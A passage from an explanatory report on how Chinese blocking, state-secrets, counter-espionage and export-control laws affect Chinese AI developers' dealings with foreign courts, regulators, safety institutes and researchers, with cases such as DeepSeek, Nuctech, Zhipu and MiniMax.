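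A company that breaches Article 36 faces a fine of RMB 100,000 to 1 million, and responsible staff face RMB 10,000 to 100,000. If the consequences are serious, the fines are RMB 1 million to 5 million for the company and RMB 50,000 to 500,000 for the staff, and officials can suspend the business or revoke its licence. A company that breaches Article 41 of the personal information law faces a fine of up to 5% of turnover, so a handover that includes user data can bring a larger fine.

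### Who approves, and how

Neither law names the approving body. The Ministry of Justice has taken the lead in court cases, with different procedures for criminal and civil cases. Lawyers at Jingtian & Gongcheng describe both in CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025).

A dedicated office in the ministry reviews foreign requests for criminal evidence. A company that receives a direct request from a foreign prosecutor must report it to this office within 30 days. The office then decides whether to require the prosecutor to file a formal request for judicial assistance. If the prosecutor doesn't file one, or if China rejects it, the company must not hand over anything.

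A company that wants to submit evidence in its own defence applies to the same office. The company describes the case, lists the evidence, attaches the opinion of any regulator that oversees it and explains how the recipient will protect the material. The office should decide within 60 days of accepting the application, but can extend the deadline for complex cases. Its approval replaces any CAC review.

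The practice in civil cases has changed repeatedly. Before 2023 the ministry's judicial assistance centre reviewed evidence for foreign lawsuits and arbitrations together with the Supreme People's Court and CAC. Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfer of Evidence from Mainland China* (2024) warned that the review could take months. In 2024 the centre stopped accepting arbitration cases, and by July 2025 it had told the Jingtian lawyers that it no longer accepted any civil cases. Unless the evidence contains state secrets, a company should now use CAC's ordinary transfer routes.

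A company with a small amount of non-sensitive data can therefore apparently send it to a foreign civil court without seeking approval, even though the wording of Article 36 has not changed. The evidence is the lawyers' account of what officials told them, and the lawyers expect that the practice could change again. Mayer Brown reported a similar assurance from the ministry some years earlier and noted that no legal document confirmed it.

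Inquiries by foreign regulators fit neither procedure well. A competition or AI regulator may be able to impose large fines without bringing a criminal case or a lawsuit, and neither law specifies where a company should apply in that situation. In practice, the company would have to ask both the Ministry of Justice and its own industry regulator.

### Three kinds of requester

#### A court

A foreign court plainly falls under both articles. Lawyers disagree about whether the articles also cover private arbitration tribunals, which are not state bodies. In one of Mayer Brown's cases, the Ministry of Justice treated a tribunal as a "foreign judicial body" and required approval before the client disclosed important data to it.

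American judges have often rejected the Chinese laws as a reason to withhold evidence. Some have held that Article 36 does not apply because the opposing party, not the court, asks for the documents. *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests*, from the transnational litigation blog TLB, calls this argument weak because the parties want the documents to show them to a court. In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), a magistrate judge relied on a clause that lets companies process personal information without consent when they have a legal duty to, and held that American law could create that duty. TLB objects that the clause removes only the need for consent, whereas Article 41 requires official approval.

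That is the better reading of the Chinese text, but it may not help a defendant in California. In its 1987 *Aérospatiale* decision, the US Supreme Court held that American judges need not use the Hague Evidence Convention, the treaty procedure for obtaining evidence abroad. They weigh the foreign law against American interests and often order disclosure anyway.

*中国数据主权里程碑式案件* (Yicai, 2026) describes a Chinese AI company for which this conflict was expensive. The account relies largely on the company's lawyers. In July 2020 the company, which makes software that automates office tasks, settled an American competitor's claim that it had copied code. It agreed to send its source code to an outside examiner up to once a year for three years, and to arbitrate disputes in New York. Six weeks later China added some AI technologies to its export-control catalogue. The company applied for an export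 licence, and the authorities refused it in January 2021.

The company offered to let the examiner inspect the code in China. The arbitrator rejected the offer, found a breach of contract and in May 2023 awarded the competitor US$70 million. After the case went to the Supreme People's Court for review, a Chinese court refused in October 2026 to enforce the award on public policy grounds. The ruling protects the company's assets in China, but the competitor can still try to collect in other countries. The company might have avoided the dispute by agreeing in the original contract that any inspection would take place in China.

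#### A regulator: the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models sold in the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer for technical documentation on how it built and tested a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

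The AI Office probably counts as a "law enforcement institution". The Chinese texts don't list the bodies they cover, but lawyers generally include securities regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the AI Office has comparable powers to investigate. A developer could still refer the office to published papers and model cards, but should get approval before providing an internal test report stored on a server in Hangzhou.

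Storing the documents in Europe may not solve the problem. The AI Act requires many foreign developers to appoint an EU representative who keeps a copy of the documentation for the AI Office. Article 36 would probably not apply to documents that a European subsidiary wrote and always stored in Europe. But a developer that trains its models in China creates most of its records there. On Zhou and colleagues' cautious reading, copying these records to a representative does not remove the need for approval, especially when the developer knows that a regulator will ask for them.

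#### A safety institute that proposes voluntary tests

A government institute that tests AI models but cannot issue orders or fines, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is hard to describe as a court or a law-enforcement body. Read literally, neither article would require a developer to get approval before sending such an institute test results, although the rules on ordinary transfers, exports and secrets would still apply.

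Taking part in the tests can be risky even though they are voluntary, because the articles also cover data that a company volunteers. The developer has to consider who will receive the data. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls against Chinese companies. Zhou and colleagues advise companies to assess early on whether an enforcement agency is likely to become involved. A written promise that the institute will not share the results with enforcement officials would reduce the risk, but Chinese officials might not trust it. If the institute downloads an open-weight model and tests it without the developer's help, neither article applies, because the developer provides nothing.

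### What the April 2026 regulations add

#### Foreign claims of jurisdiction

Under Article 36, a company must work out for itself whether it may answer a foreign regulator or court. Under State Council Order No. 835, the Ministry of Justice can declare that a particular foreign measure exceeds the foreign state's jurisdiction. The ministry considers whether the measure breaks international law, whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies. Once the ministry makes a public declaration, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so. A Chinese company that has to comply with the foreign measure can apply to the ministry for an exemption.

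The ministry first used this power on 15 May 2026, in a case involving Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024, EU officials investigating foreign subsidies had inspected its Polish and Dutch offices without warning and asked for staff emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech refused, citing the Data Security Law, China Daily reported. A court heard its lawsuit against the inspections in April 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*.

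In August the ministry made a second declaration, about the EU's subsidy inquiry into JD.com's planned takeover of the German retailer Ceconomy. The declaration was aimed at demands for information located in China and, as CMS's *State Council Decree 835* points out, did not dispute the EU's right to review the takeover. It did not specify which demands were excessive, so a supplier or bank that receives a questionnaire has to guess whether the questions are among them.

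A company that ignores a declaration faces less severe consequences than some commentary suggests. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"*, officials may summon the company and order it to change course, and Chinese people or companies that suffer harm may sue it. The fines, travel limits and data-transfer bans apply to anyone who defies a separate "prohibition order" or official countermeasures. Officials can also put foreign organisations that help carry out a measure on a "malicious entity list", freeze their assets in China and forbid Chinese companies to send them data. As of August 2026, the ministry had issued no prohibition order and nobody was publicly known to be on the list.

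The ministry could make a similar declaration about the AI Office. *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction* (Roberts, Zhang and Ke, 2026) predicts that information requests under other EU laws, such as the Digital Markets Act, could also lead to countermeasures. The ministry would have a weaker case against a request for the documentation of a model sold in Europe than against a demand for a Chinese bank's loan records, because the request is more closely connected to Europe. But the criteria are broad enough for it to object if relations with the EU deteriorate.

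A declaration does not protect the company in Europe. *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) explains that EU law does not excuse a company because another government has forbidden it to comply. In subsidy cases, the Commission also draws conclusions from a refusal. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash* describes an inquiry into Chinese paper makers in 2010 and 2011, in which Chinese banks withheld loan records. The Commission used higher interest rates from elsewhere to calculate the subsidy, and the EU courts upheld its decision.

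#### Gathering information inside China

Article 13 of State Council Order No. 834, on supply-chain security, forbids anyone to investigate or gather information about supply chains in China "in violation of relevant state provisions", which the order does not identify. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) warns that the ban could cover supplier questionnaires, site inspections and audits for forced labour.

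The order could cover the information a foreign auditor collects by asking where a developer bought its chips, which data centres it rents and what it would do if a supplier withdrew. Safety agreements that limit or verify computing power would need answers to such questions, so a Chinese partner would be wise to ask officials before an auditor visits. A foreign evaluator who only asks a chatbot dangerous questions learns nothing about supply chains.

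#### The government's case, and other blocking laws

Chinese officials present these rules as a defence of sovereignty. MOFCOM argued in May 2026 that the EU had demanded large amounts of information unrelated to its inquiries, compelled Chinese banks to cooperate and disrupted normal business in Europe. MOFCOM wants governments to settle such disputes through dialogue. The declarations do not identify the EU's demands, so outsiders cannot judge whether those demands were excessive. The more general argument, that a state seeking evidence in another state's territory should ask that state for it, also underlies the Hague Evidence Convention, which China and the United States have both joined.

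Other governments have similar laws. France makes it a crime to give certain commercial or technical documents to foreign authorities outside official channels, and a 1996 EU regulation bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions.

### How DeepSeek dealt with foreign data regulators

DeepSeek has responded differently from country to country. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked what personal data the company collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. It did not say that Chinese law prevented it from answering. The authority called the reply completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

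DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. In February 2025 it appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, including the text of users' prompts, which it sent to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek explained the transfers, stopped sending the prompts and supplied a Korean privacy policy. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

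Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app, stop sending German users' data to China or meet the EU's conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp concluded that the company had not provided convincing evidence that the data were protected in China to EU standards, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

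As far as the regulators' public statements show, DeepSeek gave them explanations and policy documents, not user records or model files. Records of Korean users stored in China would have fallen under Article 41. It is less certain whether an explanation written for a regulator counts as "data stored in China". It is also not publicly known whether DeepSeek asked for approval before answering the Korean commission.

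DeepSeek later became more cooperative in Italy too, though with a different authority, the competition regulator. In June 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case around the turn of the year, after the company made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek could meet those commitments by changing what Italian users see, without giving the regulator any user data from China.

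## When does talking about AI work become a secrets or espionage offence?

A researcher at a Chinese AI company commits a crime by unlawfully giving state secrets to a foreigner. Passing on unpublished, unclassified information can also be a crime if it concerns national security and the researcher should have known that. Conversations about published research are usually safe. Staff who work on military or police projects face the clearest risk. Other staff who discuss unpublished work may struggle to judge the risk, because officials might later connect that work with national security.

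### State secrets

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), revised version in force since May 2024, defines state secrets as matters that bear on national security and interests, that officials have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. The law lists seven fields in which secrets can arise, including defence, economic development, and science and technology. It classifies secrets as top secret, secret or confidential. Unless another rule applies, these classifications last up to 30, 20 and 10 years respectively, according to the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024).

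Officials must follow a procedure to classify information, so a valuable new training method is not automatically a state secret. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, alone or with other central bodies, lists what is secret in each field, and the Central Military Commission does so for military matters. Central and provincial bodies can classify information at all three levels of secrecy, and city governments can do so at the lower two. They can also authorise a company that does classified work for them to classify specific matters.

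Outsiders often cannot check the lists, because the secrecy administration's 2025 classification rules have authorities share each list only with those it concerns and let them classify the list itself. The same rules bar officials from classifying trade secrets, private personal information or anything already lawfully public. A published paper is therefore much safer to discuss than experiments left out of it.

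Under the State Council's implementing regulations, an organisation that thinks something may be secret but cannot find it on a list must propose a secrecy level, protect the material and report it within ten working days. The secrecy authorities then have ten working days to decide. This procedure is for state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets, so a start-up that handles none has no equivalent right to an answer.

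The State Secrets Law forbids people to mention state secrets in private contacts or messages, so it applies at an informal dinner as much as at a conference talk. State bodies can lawfully share secrets with foreigners only after a review and a confidentiality agreement.

A chatbot developer may also have to act when its users leak secrets. Network operators that find a suspected state secret in users' posts must stop transmitting it, keep records and report it. In serious cases, an operator that fails to contain a leak or cooperate with investigators faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000. As worded, the duty seems to cover posts rather than private prompts, so it may not apply to the police material that Anthropic said it had received through DeepSeek. A developer that found such material would still be unwise to discuss it with a foreign laboratory before telling the authorities.

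### Work secrets

The 2024 revision added "work secrets" to the law. These are matters that state bodies and related organisations produce or obtain while performing their functions, and that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. An unpublished draft rule on AI could be a work secret.

Lawyers disagreed about how much this changed. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) warned that "work secrets" was unclear and that officials could read it expansively. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* treated most of the revision, except for work secrets, as modernisation that would have little effect on business. Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, replied that the term came from the 2005 Civil Servant Law and was aimed at officials. It compared the term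 to the American category of "controlled unclassified information", but conceded that the new wording was ambiguous and that companies had reason to worry.

The implementing regulations, issued a few months later, mostly support Geotechnopolit's reading. Central bodies define the work secrets in their own fields, and the penalty for a serious leak is disciplinary action against the responsible managers and staff. But companies do have duties under other rules, such as the Counter-Espionage Law, which requires every organisation and citizen to keep any counter-espionage work secrets they know. So if state security officers questioned a company about a foreign partner, the company might not be allowed to tell the partner.

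An official's unpublished instruction to a company could be a work secret. If a ministry asked a developer to stay away from a foreign meeting, the developer might hesitate to tell the organisers the real reason. This is an inference from the definition of a work secret, and whether it holds would depend on the ministry's list of work secrets.

### Data that become secret when combined

Facts that are harmless separately can become a state secret when combined. The State Secrets Law requires organisations that handle secrets to protect such combinations. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* describes this as a duty to secure data that might become secret once linked with other data. Under the 2025 classification rules, combined data of "a certain precision or scale" may meet the definition of a state secret even if no list mentions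 them. The rules give no numerical threshold. The holder of such data must protect them and ask the central body for that industry to decide.

A table of every large developer's chips, data centres and suppliers might reveal China's total computing capacity, whereas one developer's chip count reveals little about the country. It is unclear whether officials could classify such a table if it came entirely from public filings, because they are not allowed to classify information that is already lawfully public.

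In Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026), the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign agencies use the same technique to assemble public fragments into core secrets, a practice it called "jigsaw-style" intelligence gathering. Most of its examples were photographs of weapons, but it also told people to be wary of clients who repeatedly ask for sensitive parameters under the guise of academic or commercial cooperation. A foreign evaluator who asks about a model's size, then its training data and then its computing budget may be doing ordinary research, but the requests would look similar to those the ministry warned about.

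### Staff who handle secrets

Employers must vet people before they start in posts that involve state secrets, train them and have them sign a secrecy pledge. Employers also class these staff as core, important or general according to how much secret material they handle.

People in secrets posts also need approval to leave China. The employer's personnel and secrecy offices give an opinion, and the decision is made by whoever approves the organisation's staff and foreign affairs matters. Employees cannot get approval if the authorities believe the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. They receive secrecy training before travelling and must report on what happened abroad. These rules apply only to people in secrets posts and are separate from the exit controls on other AI staff.

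When such employees leave, they return documents and equipment, lose access to classified systems, and sign another pledge. They then enter a restricted period, during which they may not take a job or leave China in breach of secrecy rules. The length of this period depends on the sensitivity of the post, and the duty to keep the secrets continues after it ends. The law also entitles staff to compensation for restrictions on their rights, but leaves the amount to other rules.

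The ministry has criticised people who see the restricted period as a limit on their freedom or a "career shackle", the South China Morning Post reported. It cited a retired state-owned company employee surnamed Feng, who got classified information from former colleagues for a foreign agency that paid him a "consulting fee". He was sentenced to six years in prison. For a foreign laboratory hiring an engineer from a Chinese defence contractor, the restricted period may matter more than the engineer's employment contract.

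### Espionage after the 2023 revision

Before July 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law covered stealing, buying or unlawfully supplying state secrets and "intelligence". The revised law also covers other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests". It does not define national security or interests for this purpose, and a document can be covered without a secrecy mark.

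A Chinese person can commit this type of espionage by colluding with any foreign organisation or individual, not only an intelligence agency. The supply must also be unlawful, and a talk about a published paper would not meet that condition. It is harder to tell whether sharing unpublished test results would be unlawful, because no public list identifies which results count as related to national security.

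If an act of espionage is not serious enough to be a crime, officials can detain a person for up to 15 days and fine them up to RMB 50,000. They can fine a company up to RMB 500,000. Either fine can be higher if the offender made large profits. Espionage that is a crime carries much heavier penalties under the Criminal Law.

| Article of the Criminal Law | Conduct | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Joining a spy organisation or accepting its tasks | Ten years to life, or three to ten years in less serious cases |
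| 111 | Stealing, buying or unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence for foreigners | Five to ten years; ten years to life in especially serious cases; up to five years in minor cases |
| 219-1 | Stealing, buying or unlawfully supplying trade secrets for foreigners | Up to five years, or longer in serious cases |
| 282 | Obtaining state secrets by theft, spying or purchase | Up to three years, or three to seven in serious cases |
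| 398 | Leaking state secrets deliberately or negligently, in serious circumstances | Up to three years, or three to seven in especially serious cases |

Courts can impose the death penalty under Articles 110 and 111 if the harm is especially grave.

Article 111 is the most relevant to a conversation with a foreigner. It does not include the "other documents" that the 2023 revision added, but its term "intelligence" is nearly as broad. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as matters that concern national security and interests and that are unpublished or should not be published. The court also held that a person can be guilty over unmarked material if they should have known that it concerned national security. The 2023 revision therefore widened the administrative offence more than the crime.

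In a criminal case, secrecy officials assess whether the information was a state secret or intelligence. They do this after the conversation, so the speaker can't know their conclusion beforehand. The implementing regulations give the officials 30 days, which they can extend by another 30.

Trade secrets are usually easier for a company to manage, because the company decides what to disclose. *New Chinese trade secret regulations take effect* (Cheng, 2026) reported that rules in force since June 2026 explicitly protect data and algorithms. For cross-border collaboration, the rules call for access controls, the removal of sensitive details and records of who used the data. An engineer who gives a foreign friend an employer's unpublished algorithm could commit a crime under Article 219-1 even if the algorithm has nothing to do with national security.

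### Which AI developers are covered?

Secrecy rules plainly cover a developer that builds AI for weapons or installs classified government systems. It needs a secrecy qualification from the authorities, which it can lose after a serious leak. To qualify, it must have existed in China for at least a year and had no leaks in the past year, and normally only Chinese nationals may do the classified work. Companies can do some other classified work without this qualification, but they must still sign a secrecy agreement and meet the security conditions.

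The strictest duties apply to particular posts. An engineer on a consumer chatbot might not handle any secrets, even if colleagues at the same company do work for the army. The company may still apply one cautious policy to everyone, because that is easier to enforce and a leak by anyone could endanger its contracts.

It is unclear whether a commercial developer with no such contracts is covered. A developer does not learn military secrets just because the army downloads its open-weight model. The engineers Anthropic described as building a case system for a city police force would be much closer to official secrets than DeepSeek, whose model they were using. The developer's position would change if the police sent it their records to fix a fault, or asked it to adapt the model.

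It is hard to tell from outside whether an AI company's staff hold posts that involve Chinese state secrets. In January 2025, for example, the US government added Zhipu, a Beijing developer with state-backed investors, to an export blacklist, alleging that its research helped to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu rejected the allegation. Neither the listing nor the denial shows whether its staff hold such posts.

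### Do vague boundaries make people silent?

Critics of these laws argue that people will avoid even lawful conversations. An employee who answers a foreigner's question gains little personally, but could face prison if officials later decide that the answer concerned national security. Outsiders may be unable to see the secrecy lists, and a company that handles no secrets cannot use the formal procedure for doubtful cases. Its lawyers will probably advise staff to say less than the law allows. Even a few frightening prosecutions could be enough to deter people.

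The Ministry of State Security's published cases mostly involve conduct well beyond a conversation about research:

- Liang (2024), in *Public warned to beware of espionage*, described a military engineer who gave technological secrets to a foreign spy and received 15 years in prison.
- In another case, a foreign metals company bribed a rare-earth executive for seven classified secrets, Global Times reported. The same article described a former chip engineer who gave away core production processes in breach of his confidentiality duties.
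- Global Times' *Chinese tech firm employee punished for leaking confidential information* (2025) covered an employee of a major technology company who changed jobs repeatedly within three years and sold classified information to foreign intelligence agencies.
- Three cases published in November 2026 included two men who photographed military sites for foreign agents, according to Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases involving online romance, job offers* (2026).

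These cases suggest that payment, military targets and plainly confidential material matter more to the ministry than ordinary scientific exchange. But the ministry chooses which cases to publish and has reason to pick clear ones that will persuade the public, so the cases are weak evidence of how it treats borderline conduct.

One published case began with academic discussion. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026) describes a man surnamed Zhang who had worked on a classified project during his doctorate in China. While he was a postdoctoral researcher abroad, a supposed investment consultant hired him to advise on academic topics in his field. The questions gradually turned to his earlier research and the progress of classified projects, and Zhang disclosed some internal information. After returning to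 a defence institute, he became suspicious, cut off contact and told his employer. The state security authorities did not pursue him because he had reported the matter himself, had not known who the clients were and had caused no serious harm.

The outcome was lenient, but the story could still worry a cautious researcher. Zhang's contract looked legitimate, the early questions were harmless, and he was safe only because officials accepted his explanation. Researchers who read the story will learn to report odd approaches, and some may decide to turn down all foreign consulting work.

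Two other cases are less reassuring because, although neither concerned AI safety, both involved expert knowledge of the kind that foreign partners seek from AI developers. In 2023 police raided the offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connected clients with paid industry experts. State television reported that one expert, a senior researcher at a state-owned company, had been sentenced to six years in prison for giving secrets to foreigners. In December 2023 officials detained a South Korean engineer who had worked for a Chinese memory-chip maker, on suspicion of passing chip information to South Korea. His family said he had no access to key technology.

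#### Official warnings about AI

As early as October 2024, the Ministry of State Security, which leads China's counter-espionage work, warned that AI tools could leak sensitive data or infer it from information about people who handle secrets (Global Times, *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI*, 2024). In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, set out six AI risks in CAC's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. If Chen sees a foreign model's hacking ability as a national security matter, a Chinese developer has reason to assume that he would see unpublished tests of its own model's hacking ability the same way.

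American statements also give the government reason to fear spying. In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that Chinese companies in fields including AI were legitimate espionage targets. MOFCOM objected strongly and threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). After such a statement, any government would be more suspicious of Americans who ask its AI engineers about unpublished work, so genuine safety researchers may find it harder to get answers.

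Secrecy officials also want ordinary people to feel responsible for protecting secrets. The secrecy-education outlet 保密观 wrote in an April 2026 article that nobody is an "outsider" to secrecy and that secrecy work must reach wherever national security extends. Such campaigns may prevent leaks, but they also encourage people to treat unclear subjects as forbidden.

#### What researchers say

Most survey evidence on self-censorship comes from China studies, not AI. In a study published in 2020, Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 foreign scholars of China. About 9% said Chinese authorities had called them in for a talk in the previous ten years, while about 70% agreed that self-censorship was a concern in their field. The gap suggests that worry extends well beyond the people officials contact.

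The survey predates both revised laws, so it cannot measure the effect of the new wording. Most of the scholars studied politics, history or society and worked abroad. An AI engineer in Hangzhou has more to lose, with an employer, a family and a career in China, but usually works on less politically sensitive subjects.

Chinese AI developers still publish their research. In September 2025, for example, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* on how it trained its R1 model, including the cost and the results of safety tests. This is evidence against the strong claim that vague laws stop companies from revealing anything important. But vague laws are more likely to deter informal conversations than publication, because a company's lawyers can check a paper line by line but can't check an engineer's answer to an unexpected question. Researchers need those conversations when they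 want to know why an experiment failed or what a colleague left out of a paper.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

China has specific confidentiality rules for companies that sell shares abroad, which must disclose a great deal to foreigners. The securities regulator, the finance ministry and the secrecy and archives administrations issued the rules in February 2023, and they took effect on 31 March. They cover listings in Hong Kong, including those of foreign holding companies whose main business is in mainland China.

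A company must check the contents of documents before publishing them or giving them to banks, auditors, other advisers or foreign regulators. If they contain state secrets or a state body's work secrets, it needs approval from the responsible authority and must notify the secrecy administration. If it is unsure whether something is secret, it asks the secrecy administration about state secrets and the authority that oversees the relevant business about work secrets. It must also follow any procedures the relevant rules require for other documents that could harm national security or the public interest if leaked.

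The company gives its advisers a written statement of how it handled sensitive material. Advisers need approval to move working papers they produce in mainland China out of the mainland. The company must get consent from the Chinese securities regulator or another competent authority before cooperating with a foreign regulator's inspection or investigation.

These rules also qualify Geotechnopolit's argument about work secrets. They directly require companies to protect the work secrets of state bodies, and did so a year before the State Secrets Law mentioned the term. But they also name an authority that companies can ask when they are unsure, which the State Secrets Law does not do for an ordinary developer.

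Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In its listing documents, Zhipu reported 2024 revenue of RMB 312 million and a loss of almost RMB 3 billion. It disclosed that computing services took up about 70% of its research spending in the first half of 2025, and that most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. It also discussed its place on the American blacklist. MiniMax disclosed that over 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China, and described a copyright lawsuit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery.

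Both developers told foreign investors about their finances and legal risks in detail, even though computing budgets and foreign sanctions are sensitive subjects for a Chinese AI company. The secrecy laws did not prevent this, but the companies had a strong commercial reason to disclose, months to prepare and officials they could consult. The prospectuses are poor evidence that a developer would feel free to discuss with a foreign laboratory how to break a model's safeguards, because investors did not need to know that. An engineer invited to a safety workshop a week away also has much less time to get an answer from the secrecy administration than a company preparing to list.

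## Which AI technology needs permission to leave China?

Most AI technology can leave China without a licence, except for what is listed in the export catalogue. Until 2026 the catalogue's AI entries covered a few functions, such as content recommendation and speech synthesis. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed 23 more, which would cover the country's strongest models. The proposal, Announcement No. 48, is a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the technologies it lists since the day it came out.

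### How the catalogue works

Companies may not export prohibited technology from China, and they need a licence to export restricted technology. They may export any other technology freely, but must still file the contract with the commerce authorities.

Each entry has a code, which CSET explains in its translation of the 2025 edition. The 2026 draft lists the largest models under 266504X. The first two digits give the year, the next two the industry and the next two the entry's place in the sequence. The final letter is X for a restricted technology and J for a prohibited one.

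The catalogue does not explain how officials review an application, as CSET points out. The State Council's regulation on technology trade does. It defines an export as a transfer of technology from China to another country through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, a phrase wide enough to include some unpaid research partnerships. To export a restricted technology, a company goes through these steps:

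1. It applies to the commerce authorities, who review the application with the science authorities within 30 working days.
2. If they agree in principle, they issue a letter of intent. Only then may the company begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party and sign a contract.
3. It submits the signed contract. Officials have 15 working days to decide on the licence, and the contract takes effect when they issue it.

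The second step complicates joint projects because the company needs approval before it can settle the details with its partner. For data reviews by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), by contrast, the company must agree on a legal document with the recipient before it applies. A developer that wants to export a restricted model together with data that need a CAC assessment would therefore have to start with MOFCOM.

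A company that exports a listed technology without permission can lose its earnings from the deal and pay a fine of one to five times that amount. Serious cases are crimes, and since September 2026 officials have also been able to stop the people involved from leaving China. Officials do refuse licences, and they refused one to the office-automation company that had promised to show its source code to an American competitor's examiner.

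#### The difference from dual-use control

China also controls the export of dual-use items, which are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. MOFCOM runs both systems, but dual-use controls are based on the Export Control Law and have their own lists. One is 商务部's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), the licensing list that MOFCOM and the customs administration issued for 2026. According to Geopolitechs, when the State Council published its dual-use regulations, officials described a single control list that they would adjust as technology developed.

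Buyers face closer scrutiny under dual-use control. The exporter must show who will finally use the item and for what purpose, and MOFCOM can put foreign companies on a list of restricted buyers. The Export Control Law also counts a Chinese company's transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside China as an export, whereas under the catalogue the technology has to leave the country. If a German engineer studies restricted code in a Shanghai office, the company has probably not exported it under the catalogue unless he takes a copy home.

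### From TikTok's algorithm to the strongest models

On 28 August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the two ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. Observers took one new entry, "personalized push technology based on data analysis", to cover TikTok's recommendation algorithm, according to IT Architects Alliance's *Will TikTok’s Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?* The entry restricted exports rather than banning them, so ByteDance could sell the algorithm if it obtained a licence. This gave the government a veto over the most valuable part of the sale, though the revision did not mention TikTok. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, suggested at the time that the company consider pausing its negotiations.

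The 2020 catalogue entries described what a technology does without setting a performance threshold, so they applied to both weak and strong systems. The 2023 and 2025 revisions kept the entry on recommendation technology and added none specifically for large language models. Chinese developers released the weights of such models throughout this period.

Some Chinese researchers called officials' management of the catalogue "weak", according to a summary of their work by the consultancy Trivium on the site Personal Learnings. The summary describes the system as opaque, slow and more reactive than strategic. The researchers proposed three tests, modelled on American practice, for deciding which technologies to restrict.

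Officials began closed-door talks about the most advanced AI models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. MOFCOM led the talks, which also involved the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the best models, including unreleased ones.

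The October draft is milder than that. It leaves online access alone and offers fast licences for open releases. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions, attribute the change to the consultation. They are quoted in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), the account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV that announced the first registrations. The lawyers compared the October text with a version from a few months earlier and found that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed, and had taken up many of the companies' concerns. However, the earlier version is not public and the post was written to defend the policy, so it is unclear whether the companies won real concessions or officials never seriously intended the strictest option.

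### What companies must already do

The registration duty began on 16 October 2026 and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any technology in the draft, a company must enter the transaction in MOFCOM's online system. Companies must also register exports that had started but not finished by 16 October.

The Ministry of Commerce lists four situations in which a company must register:

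- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
- It licenses technology from China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign party.
- MOFCOM requires registration by a notice or in some similar way.

The third situation covers a foreign takeover even if no files leave China. Manus, the agent developer whose sale to Meta the government blocked in 2026, would have had to register under it if its agent technology was still Chinese-owned and met the draft's tests.

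The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the technology's purpose and the value of the deal. It suits a sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and no price. A company that sends several technologies to one recipient at the same time can put them on one form.

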